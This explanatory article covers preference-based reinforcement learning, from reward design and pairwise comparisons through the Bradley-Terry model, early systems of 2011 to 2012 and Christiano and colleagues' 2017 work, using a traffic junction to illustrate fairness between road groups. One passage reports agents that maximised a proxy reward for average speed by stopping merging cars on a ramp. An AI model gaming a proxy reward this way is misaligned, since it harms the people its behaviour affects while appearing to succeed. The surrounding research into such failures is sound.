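# Preference-based reinforcement learning from trajectory comparisons, and why fairness-aware versions change it

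## Rewards, trajectories and pairwise comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) is a way to train a computer program when nobody has defined a numerical measure of good behaviour. People watch pairs of short recordings of the program's behaviour and pick the one they prefer. A model fitted to their choices assigns numerical rewards to behaviour, and the program learns to maximise that reward. Researchers have applied the method to simulated robots and video games, and a version of it to large language models.

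Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function that an engineer supplies. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, give the usual motive for doing without one, which is that designing it often takes a great deal of prior knowledge about the task. Using comparisons instead moves that burden from the engineer to whoever does the comparing. It also raises questions of fairness when a program's behaviour affects more than one person, or when more than one person does the judging.

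### The decision process

Suppose a program controls the traffic lights where two roads cross. The program is the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. A state describes the situation at one moment, which here means how many cars are waiting on each road and which road has a green light. An action is something the agent can do in that state, here either keeping the lights as they are or switching them. The environment then moves to a new state, which depends partly on chance because cars arrive at unpredictable times. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action.

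Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from the start of a run to its end. A trajectory segment is a short stretch of that sequence. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) define segments using observations instead of states, because an agent often sees only part of the situation, such as what a camera captures.

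In the ordinary setting each step also brings a reward, a number $r$. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, write the return of a trajectory as

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, r_{t+1},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that arrives ten steps late counts for about a third of an immediate one. The learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return, averaging over the chance events. The plain sum of rewards inside one segment is its partial return.

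A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. PbRL removes the reward function, which leaves enough to simulate behaviour but no way to rank it. The review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces the reward function with a preference relation, which gives, for any two trajectories $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, the probability $\rho(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)$ that the first is preferred. The agent does not observe $\rho$ directly, only individual answers from a teacher, the person or program that responds to its queries.

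### Why written rewards go wrong

Writing a reward by hand is difficult even for experts who know what the agent should do. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then gave 30 experts a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. The reward consists of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Even so, 53% of the experts wrote rewards whose best policy departed significantly from what they intended. If the reward for not being thirsty is too high, for instance, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink. Booth and colleagues attribute part of the problem to experts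 scoring each situation by how good it looked, while the algorithm adds the scores up over time.

A reward with more weights is harder to tune. Muslimani and colleagues asked practitioners with advanced degrees to tune the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. One group worked without a summary score of how well their weights matched an expert's choices. They adjusted the weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts. That figure is rough, because the group had only five members and the standard error was 20 percentage points. A second group, which saw the score, reached 63%.

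Having a language model write the reward function does not reliably help. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 write rewards from very detailed descriptions, which were written by another model that had access to the true reward. They measured agreement between the written and true rewards on a scale from −1 to 1. In a highway task, agreement was perfect when the true reward was the average speed of all vehicles, but fell to 0.17 when the true reward also weighed speed against safe distances. Trade-offs may not be the only cause, because agreement was nearly as low (0.21) in an insulin-dosing task whose true reward put health risk first.

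Traffic also provides a clear example of a reward that looks sensible but harms some people. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents to control a few automated cars in a simulated highway merge. The aim was to keep journeys short, but the agents were rewarded for high average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge the automated cars, which slowed highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop those cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because far more cars were on the highway than on the ramp, but it made the average journey much longer because the people in the stopped cars were stuck.

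Average speed was a reasonable choice of reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) show in *Correlated Proxies* that it correlates with short journeys under ordinary human driving. The correlation breaks down when an algorithm maximises average speed, because the algorithm moves away from the kind of driving in which the two measures agreed. They add that a reward learned from human data can fail in the same way. Learning a reward from comparisons therefore does not guarantee that it is right.

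A written reward can also settle a question of distribution that nobody explicitly asked. In *Ramp Metering Control via Hybrid State Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward for controlling a highway entrance gives a weight of 1.5 to speed where the ramp joins the main road and a weight of −1 to the length of the ramp queue. A heavy extra penalty begins when the ramp is 90% full. Below that point, the queue penalty is at most 0.9, which is less than merge speed alone can add to the reward. That balance may be right, but the weights contain a judgment about how much one group of drivers should wait for another.

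### Comparing and scoring

When the reward has to come from people, most PbRL methods have them compare segments rather than score each one directly, for example out of ten. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially in the study's simulated robot tasks.

Older experiments on simpler material point the same way. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 people per task. Some people entered numbers and others picked the larger of two. Shah and colleagues then turned the numbers into comparisons, so as to count mistakes in the same way for both groups. Direct comparison had the lower error in all seven tasks, though the margin varied a great deal:

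| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

The taglines have no correct answer, so "error" there means disagreement between people. Comparisons saved time partly because each pair needed one answer, while scorers gave two. Comparisons also led to fewer errors, which suggests that people do not compare two things by first scoring each. If they did, asking for comparisons should in principle never do better, because a set of scores already contains every comparison one could draw from it.

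Scores are also hard to compare when several people give them. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) warns that even after careful training, the scale varies from person to person, and for the same person from day to day, so one judge's seven may be another's five. Pairwise comparisons don't need this calibration, because judges only say which of two options is better.

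Pairwise comparisons also have drawbacks. Each one yields a single bit, and in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) point out that a judge who sees two bad segments can at most call them equal, but can't say that both are bad. They also cite *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, in which White, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained agents from ratings of single trajectories and reported that people found rating less effortful than comparing. Comparing every pair also takes many judgments, since 100 items make 4,950 pairs. When 15 experts judged paintings for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), rating took about 7 hours in all and comparing took about 108, although a single comparison took only 21 to 28 seconds.

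*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) recommends picking the best items from a large pool by first using ratings to find the good ones, then using comparisons to rank those. PbRL avoids some of the work of comparing because its reward model generalizes from some segments to similar ones, so people don't have to compare every pair. The claim that comparing is easier seems sound for a single judgment in many tasks, but much less so for a whole project.

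### The Bradley-Terry model

People do not always make the same choice when they compare the same pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants chose between pairs of chatbot answers, then judged the same pairs again three days later with their earlier choices hidden. They picked the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much" better and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly" better. A usable model of choice should therefore give probabilities that move towards certainty as the gap between the two items widens.

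The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, does so with one score per item. If item $i$ has score $s_i$ and item $j$ has score $s_j$, the probability that a judge prefers $i$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}.$$

Two trajectories with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring trajectory's chance to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 5 to more than 99%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess Elo ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

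The right-hand side depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to both leaves every probability unchanged. We therefore cannot tell from any number of comparisons whether the items are all excellent or all dreadful, and Shah and colleagues fix the scores to sum to zero. This hardly matters for choosing the best item because, as Goldberger and Rudi note, adding the same amount to every score preserves their order. Doubling the scores also preserves the order, but it turns a 73% preference into an 88% one, so the spread of the scores reflects how reliably the judge chooses.

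The model also rules out circular preferences, because it gives each item a single number. If a judge prefers A to B with probability 73%, and B to C with the same probability, the model implies that the judge prefers A to C with probability 88%, which may not be true of real judges.

In PbRL the items are segments, and the usual score is the partial return. The learner searches for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, and since 2017 that function has typically been a neural network. The formula doesn't include who made each choice, and it gives mild and strong preferences equal weight if each is recorded as a single click.

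### Judges and affected parties

Any system of this kind has two groups of people to consider: those who judge its behaviour and those whom it affects. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, most of the judges were contractors, who received a task description of one or two sentences. They judged the behaviour of simulated robots and game characters, so it affected nobody.

In other studies, the people who judge overlap with the people affected. For *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), people with paralysis judged videos of an assistive robot meant for users like themselves, so the two groups were nearly the same. The overlap is smaller in *The urban right to AI* (2026), where eighteen participants made 42,235 comparisons of images of public space on a web platform designed to be accessible to people with disabilities. The participants may well use such spaces, but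 so do many people who made no comparisons.

Fairness among the affected parties depends on how a policy divides benefits and burdens, such as who gets through the junction and who waits. Fairness can also concern the judges, in which case it depends on whose answers enter the training data and how much each answer counts when they conflict.

A policy can be fair to the judges but unfair to road users, or the reverse. Suppose that every judge lives on the busier road and they all agree. No judge has been outvoted, but the policy may still serve the other road very poorly. Or suppose that the policy serves both roads equally, but a minority of judges wanted priority for buses and were outvoted. Those judges might have a complaint even though neither road is disadvantaged. Putting affected people on the panel connects the two kinds of fairness, but they remain distinct, because if judges simply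 favour their own road, the larger group will win most comparisons.

### Two segments at a junction

The junction makes the difficulty concrete. Suppose a teacher sees two segments of equal length, each starting with long queues on both roads.

| | Cars through on road 1 | Cars through on road 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Segment A | 9 | 1 |
| Segment B | 4 | 4 |

Segment A moves ten cars and segment B moves eight. If each car is worth one point, A scores 2 points higher, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that a judge will pick it 88% of the time. But a driver on road 2 is four times as likely to get through under B, so a judge who looks first at the worse-served road will choose B.

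Cabrejas Egea (2020), in *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, simulated a real junction in Greater Manchester and tested rewards based on throughput, queue length, average speed and time spent stopped, among others. The study compared them all by total waiting time, which is the same whether the waiting falls on one road or on both. Other rules, known as welfare functions, turn a pair like (9, 1) into one number and can account for how evenly the total is shared.

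The length of the segment also matters. If A alternates with its mirror image, so that road 2 gets the nine cars next time, each road moves ten cars over two segments, compared with eight if B is repeated. A would then be part of a policy that serves drivers on both roads better. If road 1 gets the nine every time, drivers on road 2 have a grievance that no single segment can fully show.

A teacher might also decline to choose. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) argue that a teacher who can't rank two options hasn't failed when the objectives conflict, as speed and safety do in driving. They treat "incomparable" as a separate answer from "equally good".

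## Early systems that learned from trajectory comparisons, 2011 to 2012

In 2011 and 2012, three research groups published systems that learned behaviour from comparisons of trajectories. Each group's system learned something different from the comparisons, and Wirth and colleagues later classified the field's methods by what they learn. Some methods learn a policy directly. Others learn a preference model, which predicts which of two options the teacher would prefer, or a utility function, which gives each trajectory a number. Utility functions became the usual choice, although they cannot leave two outcomes unranked, as one of the early systems could.

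In all three groups' experiments, programs answered the queries in place of people.

### Scoring a robot's demonstrations

In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag wanted to train swarms of small robots. Engineers may know what the swarm should do but not what each robot should do, so they can't write a reward for one robot or demonstrate the right behaviour. Accurate simulators are also hard to build, partly because the robots differ slightly. But a person can watch two runs and tell which came closer to the goal.

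The method repeats four steps. The robot runs a policy, the teacher ranks the run against earlier ones, the algorithm fits a utility function to the ranking, and a search finds a new policy to try. The algorithm describes each run using the robot's own log of sensor readings and motor commands. It groups similar log entries into clusters and records the fraction of time the robot spent in each, so nobody has to decide in advance which features matter. If $\mu_i$ is the fraction of time in cluster $i$, the utility of the run is

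$$J(\mu) = \sum_i w_i\, \mu_i .$$

A ranking support vector machine sets the weights $w_i$. It is trained to find small weights that score each preferred run at least 1 point above the other run in its pair, with a penalty for each pair where the lead is smaller. The resulting score works much like an average reward per time step, with one reward per cluster, and does not depend on the order of events.

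The search for the next policy adds a bonus to $J$ for visiting different clusters from those visited in earlier runs. Without the bonus, $J$ would not reward exploration, because a cluster the robot has never visited has a weight of zero.

In a simulated maze, a robot with eight short-range infrared sensors had to reach the far end. A program acted as the teacher and preferred runs that got closer to the end or reached it sooner. The robot succeeded after an average of 39 demonstrations when the search used a learned utility to filter out poor candidates, compared with 140 when it consulted the teacher directly. When two robots had to explore an arena while staying close together, learning a utility made the search about ten times faster. It did not help on a four-by-four grid, where a search that only looked for new behaviour found an optimal policy after about 20 demonstrations, compared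 with about 30 for the full method.

These counts understate the teacher's work, because ranking a run against all earlier ones takes more than one comparison. Even an efficient procedure can need six comparisons to place a new run among 38 others.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, reduced the query to a single question, which was whether the new run was better than the best one so far. They also chose the runs more carefully. After a few answers, many different sets of weights still fit. Some would place a candidate run $u$ above the current best run $u^*$, and others would place it below. The ideal criterion takes the higher of the two utilities under each set of weights, then averages over all the sets that fit:

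$$\mathrm{EUS}(u) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\max(\langle w, u\rangle,\ \langle w, u^*\rangle)\big],$$

where $\langle w, u\rangle$ is the utility of $u$ under weights $w$. This favours candidates with a reasonable chance of being a large improvement. The average is too expensive to compute exactly, so Akrour and colleagues approximated it by fitting the weights twice, once for each answer the teacher might give.

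The APRIL paper compared its method with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstration. One task was mountain car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Inverse reinforcement learning found an optimal policy after 7 rounds on average, and APRIL matched it after about 15. In a simulated cancer treatment, inverse reinforcement learning took 2 rounds and APRIL took about 15. APRIL was slower, but it started without an expert demonstration and received only one yes-or-no answer per round.

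### Inferring a target policy

Judging whole runs can take a long time. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, instead used pairs of short segments that began in the same state and usually lasted 10 steps. They assumed that the teacher has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever segment looks more like it. Let $d(\xi, \theta)$ be the expected distance between a segment $\xi$ and the segments that a policy with parameters $\theta$ would produce from the same start. If $\theta$ is the target, the probability that the teacher prefers $\xi_1$ is

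$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d(\xi_2,\theta) - d(\xi_1,\theta)}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a larger $\sigma$ means the teacher makes more mistakes. The curve has nearly the same S shape as the Bradley-Terry model's, but its input is a difference in distance from the target instead of a difference in reward.

The algorithm starts with a broad probability distribution over $\theta$. After each answer, it uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the policies that would have made that answer likely. The updated distribution has no simple formula, so the algorithm draws samples from it and uses the most probable one as its policy, without ever estimating a reward.

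Wilson and colleagues tested two ways to choose queries. The first, query by disagreement, draws two policies from the current distribution and looks for a starting state from which they behave very differently. The second, expected belief change, generates several possible queries and picks the one whose answer should change the distribution most. The second method usually did slightly better but took about ten times as long to compute.

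The system learned the target policy in all four tasks: mountain car, balancing a pole on a cart, balancing a bicycle and swinging a two-link robot into a handstand. In mountain car, 50 queries chosen by expected belief change did as well as more than 500 random ones, because random policies often produced segments that were almost impossible to tell apart. Choosing queries carefully made little difference for the bicycle or the two-link robot, which needed only 25 random queries.

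The teacher in these experiments was a program with a hand-designed target policy, and it compared segments using the same distance measure that the learner assumed. The experiments therefore show that the inference works when the learner's model of the teacher is correct, but they provide little evidence about how people would answer. Wirth and colleagues add that a meaningful distance is hard to define in many tasks.

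Distance from a target is also an imperfect measure of quality. Suppose the target policy for the junction gives road 1 the first green light and then alternates. A segment that starts with road 2 and then alternates might serve drivers just as well, but would count as a poor match.

### Ranking the actions in each state

In *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) began with a preference relation that need not cover every pair of trajectories. The notation $\sigma \succeq \sigma'$ means that $\sigma$ is at least as good as $\sigma'$. Two trajectories are equally good if each is at least as good as the other, and incomparable if neither is.

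They extended the relation to policies, which produce different trajectories with different probabilities. One policy is at least as good as another if, for every trajectory $\sigma$, it is at least as likely as the other to produce $\sigma$ or something better. Often neither of two policies is at least as good as the other, so there may be several optimal policies.

The learning algorithm works with individual actions. It takes a sample of states, tries each action in a simulator and then follows the current policy for the rest of the run. Comparing the runs shows, for example, that action 1 beats action 3 in a given state. For every pair of actions, a classifier learns to predict the winner in new states. The new policy takes the action with the most votes from these classifiers, and the process repeats. The algorithm doesn't select queries for how informative they are, and in its standard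 form it compares every pair of actions in each sampled state.

Comparisons can help even when a numerical reward is available. Fürnkranz and colleagues showed this with mountain car and a pendulum-balancing task, using preferences derived from ordinary rewards. An older method learned from a state only if one action was significantly better than all the others. The new method needed only one pair of actions in which one was clearly better. With nine possible actions in the pendulum task, 27% of states met the first condition and 78% met the second. As the number of actions rose, the older method's success rate fell, while the new method's stayed roughly constant.

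### A cancer treatment with unranked outcomes

The second test had no agreed reward. A simulated patient receives chemotherapy once a month for six months, at a dose $D$ of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1. The state consists of the tumour size $Y$ and the toxicity $X$, which measures how far the treatment has harmed the patient's general health. Each month these change by

$$\Delta Y = 0.15\max(X, X_0) - 1.2\,(D - 0.5), \qquad \Delta X = 0.1\max(Y, Y_0) + 1.2\,(D - 0.5),$$

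where $X_0$ and $Y_0$ are the starting values. A tumour that shrinks to zero does not return. The last term in each equation creates the conflict: the highest dose takes 0.6 off the tumour but adds 0.6 to toxicity, while the lowest dose adds 0.48 to the tumour and takes 0.48 off toxicity. The patient may also die, at a rate of $e^{X+Y-4}$.

Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng published this model in 2009 and trained their agent with a numerical reward that required four thresholds and eight scores, including −60 for the patient's death. Fürnkranz and colleagues considered −60 arbitrary and noted that Zhao's team had found the results sensitive to such choices.

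They replaced the scores with a partial ranking. A treatment that the patient survives beats one that the patient does not, and two treatments that both end in death are unranked. If the patient survives both, the ranking depends on Pareto dominance: one treatment is better only if it is at least as good on both final tumour size and peak toxicity, and better on one of them. Here are three invented examples in which the patient survives:

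| | Final tumour size | Peak toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Treatment 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Treatment 3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Treatment 2 beats treatment 3 on both measures. Treatment 1 is not ranked against either of them because it leaves the smallest tumour but causes the most toxicity. Both harms fall on one patient here, but the same rule applies when they fall on different people. At the junction, the rule leaves the segment that lets through 9 and 1 cars unranked against the one that lets through 4 and 4.

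The APRIL experiments used almost the same simulation but ranked every outcome. The program acting as teacher added tumour size and toxicity at the end of a twelve-month treatment and preferred the lower total. If final toxicity equals the peak in the table, the totals are 2.5, 2.0 and 2.7, so treatment 2 comes first and treatment 1 second. That order depends on weighting the two harms equally, and treatment 1 would come first if tumour size counted three times as much.

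Fürnkranz and colleagues trained their system on 1,000 simulated patients, then compared it on another 200 with four fixed doses and a policy that chose doses at random. None of the six policies beat another on both average tumour size and average toxicity. However, no random mixture of the fixed doses could improve on the learned policy's balance of the two, and the learned policy had a significantly lower death rate than the others.

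Unranked pairs only reduced the number of training examples. The final policy still had to pick one dose, so the classifiers' votes ranked all the doses in every state. Deaths probably did much to determine that ranking. The simulated risk of death depends on the sum of tumour size and toxicity, so a dose that increased the sum tended to lose comparisons even when the surviving patients' outcomes were unranked. The survival model therefore introduced a trade-off between tumour size and toxicity without anyone choosing a score for death. This seems easier to defend than scoring death at −60, but it would not help to weigh harms that don't affect survival.

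### What a single utility gained and lost

Most of the methods in the 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues learned a utility function. One practical advantage is that the algorithm needs far fewer judgments, because it can use the function to score new trajectories without asking the teacher again. In the cancer task, by contrast, Fürnkranz and colleagues compared ten pairs of runs for every pair of doses. That makes 60 comparisons in a single state, and only a program could repeat them for thousands of states.

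If the utility is a sum of rewards for individual steps, standard reinforcement learning algorithms can maximise it. Wirth and colleagues add that such a reward transfers more easily to other settings, because it does not depend on how the environment responds to actions. Christiano and colleagues scaled up this form of utility with deep neural networks in 2017.

The drawback is that every pair of outcomes now has a ranking. Wirth and colleagues point out that a scalar utility is guaranteed to exist only if every pair of trajectories is comparable. Counting unranked pairs as ties can contradict other rankings. One method they describe does this by giving each trajectory in such a pair a 50% chance of winning. But if treatment 1 ties with both treatment 2 and treatment 3, then treatments 2 and 3 must have equal utility, even though treatment 2 is better on both measures. Any utility function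 that keeps treatment 2 ahead of treatment 3 must therefore rank treatment 1 against at least one of them, even if the teacher has no view on that trade-off. Drago and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping "incomparable" as a separate answer.

Adding up rewards step by step also assumes that the teacher's judgment has the Markov property, so that the value of each step depends only on the current state and action. Peak toxicity doesn't fit this assumption. Monthly levels of 1, 1 and 1 have the same sum as 0, 0 and 3, but a lower peak. A step-by-step reward could account for the peak only if the state also recorded the highest level so far. Taking turns at the junction doesn't fit the assumption either, because a reward based only on the current queues can't reflect which road went first last time.

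The early systems could not represent disagreement between teachers, because each assumed a single teacher or a single preference relation. The move to a single utility therefore did not make disagreement any harder to represent. In the model of Wilson and colleagues, for example, two people with firm but opposite views would look like one person who often makes mistakes.

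## Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, 2017

The systems of 2011 and 2012 learned fairly small tasks from programs that stood in for people. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind used human teachers instead, and trained deep neural networks on simulated robots and Atari video games. They learned a utility function and then looked for behaviour that scores well on it, as Akrour and colleagues had, but they asked about short segments instead of whole runs, as Wilson and colleagues had. This reduced the human time needed for each comparison. They estimate that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group in less than ten times as many hours.

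Later systems have largely kept the equations from this work, and with them its assumptions about the people who judge.

### The training loop

The system contains two kinds of neural network. The policy turns each observation into an action, and the reward model turns an observation and an action into a number. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the environment, the reward model scores each step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total.
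2. The software picks pairs of segments from the recorded behaviour and sends them to a person to compare.
3. A training procedure fits the reward model to the person's answers.

These processes run asynchronously, so the reward keeps changing while the policy learns to maximise it. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy gradient algorithms, which make actions that have earned more reward more likely and had already worked with changing rewards.

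The person saw two clips, each lasting 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 time steps) in the robot tasks and about 1.7 seconds (25 time steps) in the Atari games. People needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips, but for longer clips the time they took grew in proportion to the clip's length. The team tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true.

*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) shows four buttons below the clips, labelled "Left is better", "Right is better", "It's a tie" and "Can't tell". The software stores the answer as two numbers, $\mu(1)$ and $\mu(2)$: (1, 0) for the left clip, (0, 1) for the right clip and (½, ½) for a tie. If the person can't tell, the software leaves the comparison out of the data.

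Wilson and colleagues could start both segments from the same state. Christiano and colleagues did not assume that they could reset the environment this way, so one clip might begin with the robot in mid-stride and the other with it lying on the ground. They therefore told judges to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to consider only what they saw in the clips. They also told judges of the Atari games not to worry about how the player had got into its situation.

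### From answers to rewards

Let $\hat r(o, a)$ be the reward model's score for taking action $a$ after observation $o$. The system adds up the scores within each segment and puts the two sums into the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

The sums have no discount factor, which amounts to assuming that judges don't care when something happens within a clip.

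A reward that counts cars scores junction segment A (9 and 1) at 10 and segment B (4 and 4) at 8, so $\hat P(A \succ B) = 1/(1 + e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$.

Training compares predictions like this one with the recorded answers. It looks for the reward model with the smallest total cross-entropy loss. If $p$ is the predicted probability that the judge prefers the left clip, each answer adds

$$-\mu(1)\log p - \mu(2)\log(1 - p)$$

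to the total. This amount is large when the model gave a low probability to the answer that the judge chose. With A ahead by 2 points, the possible answers have these effects:

| Answer | Stored as | Loss | Effect on A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | (1, 0) | 0.13 | Small increase |
| B is better | (0, 1) | 2.13 | Large decrease |
| Tie | (½, ½) | 1.13 | Moderate decrease |
| Can't tell | Nothing | None | None |

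Each judge's answer changes A's lead over B in proportion to the difference between the predicted probability and the answer. When A leads by 2 points, the predicted probability that a judge picks A is 0.88. The difference is then 0.12 if the judge picks A and 0.88 if the judge picks B, so one answer for B cancels about seven for A. The lead settles at 2 points if judges pick A 88% of the time.

Suppose a judge cares about evenness and always picks B. The reward model can fit that choice by giving 1 point per car on road 1 and 2 points per car on road 2, so that A scores 11 and B scores 12. But the mirror image of A, with 1 car on road 1 and 9 on road 2, then scores 19 and beats B, although this judge would object to it as much as to A.

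No other positive weights solve the problem. A and its mirror image together let through ten cars on each road, while two copies of B let through only eight. So with any positive weights, at least one of the lopsided segments must score higher than B.

If a neural network's input includes both queues, it might learn a penalty that rises steeply as either one grows, instead of just counting cars. This would favour evenness to some extent, but the network would have to learn the penalty from the comparisons, because the formula provides only a single total.

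### Noise, overfitting and scale

Christiano and colleagues added several adjustments to this basic method. They assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, on the grounds that people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, write the adjusted probability as

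$$\hat P_e = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05.$$

This lowers the prediction for A from 0.88 to 0.84. It also keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%, so that one careless click can't produce a huge loss. A random answer is right half the time, so the formula allows for mistakes on about 5% of obvious pairs. Ibarz and colleagues, who continued the Atari work, measured mistake rates of 5% to 10% among their own judges. Errors at that rate made little difference in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game in which rewards are rare.

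A neural network can easily overfit a few hundred or a few thousand answers. The team trained an ensemble of three reward networks, each on its own random sample of the answers, drawn with replacement. The system normalised each network's output separately, then averaged the three. For each network, the team held out a fraction $1/e$ of the data, about 37%, which is also the share that sampling with replacement misses on average. They adjusted a penalty on large network weights to keep the loss on the held-out answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training answers.

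The system also shifts and rescales the learned rewards to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. The comparisons can't determine the zero point, but it could affect the policy if the agent could end an episode early, since adding a positive constant to the reward at every step would reward the agent for staying alive.

Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from episodes because they wanted human answers to be the only source of guidance. An episode that stops when the robot falls over reveals that falling is bad. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screen.

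Judges began by comparing clips of an untrained policy, which made up a quarter of the robot comparisons and the first 500 in each Atari game. The rate of questions was highest at this stage and fell as training went on. The Atari reward model learned only from the latest 3,000 answers, so in a run with 5,500 answers, the earliest 2,500 were eventually no longer used.

### Choosing which clips to show

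To find informative comparisons, the system draws ten times as many pairs as it needs, has each network in the ensemble predict which option a person will prefer, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If the three networks give a 90%, 50% and 10% chance that the person will prefer A to B, the pair is a good candidate. It is a poor candidate if all three give 50%, because the predictions don't vary, even though each one rates A and B as equally likely to be preferred.

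Using the ensemble to choose pairs was one of the weaker parts of the design. Christiano and colleagues call the method a crude approximation and found that in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. They would have preferred to estimate the value of the information in each answer, as the APRIL system had tried to do with its much simpler utility function. Ibarz and colleagues found that the ensemble's choices were no better than random ones and slowed training, so they dropped the ensemble.

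More recent results suggest that the selection rule matters, but perhaps not much. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tested five ways of representing a reward model's uncertainty, each with three selection rules, on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 queries per task. Only information gain, which favours the query whose answer is expected to reveal most about the reward model's parameters, matched or beat random selection for all five. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning several objectives from preferences, gained only modestly from picking the most uncertain pairs out of a pool ten times larger than needed. The amount of behaviour in each query mattered more than which segments it contained.

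### Robots and video games

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on tasks that already had a reward function. They hid this function from the agents learning from comparisons, then used it to score the trained policies. They compared agents trained on human answers, on synthetic labels from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward, and directly on the true reward.

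| | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 8 | 7 |
| Human answers per task | 700 | 5,500 |
| Runs per task with human answers | 1 | 1 |
| Runs per task with synthetic labels or true reward | 5 | 3 |

The robot tasks included hopping, walking, swimming, reaching for a target and balancing a pendulum. With 700 synthetic labels, the agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward, although their training was less stable. With 1,400, they did slightly better than the agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the reward model had learned to give credit for behaviour that usually leads to high reward later. A human answer was worth between half a synthetic label and a whole one, depending on the task.

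Human answers did better than synthetic labels on one robot task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant. Judges were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. This gave the agent a useful intermediate goal and worked better than a similar bonus in the hand-written reward.

The Atari games were harder. In BeamRider and Pong, agents matched or nearly matched the results from the true reward with only 3,300 synthetic labels. In Seaquest and Qbert, they got near that level but learned more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved substantially but never reached it. Human labels usually worked about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse, and 5,500 human labels often gave results similar to 3,300 synthetic ones. With human labels, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Leike and colleagues,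 who co-wrote the paper, are blunter elsewhere, saying that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout.

Human answers had a clear advantage in Enduro, a racing game in which the player must overtake other cars. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes one, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. The judges favoured any progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent more to learn from.

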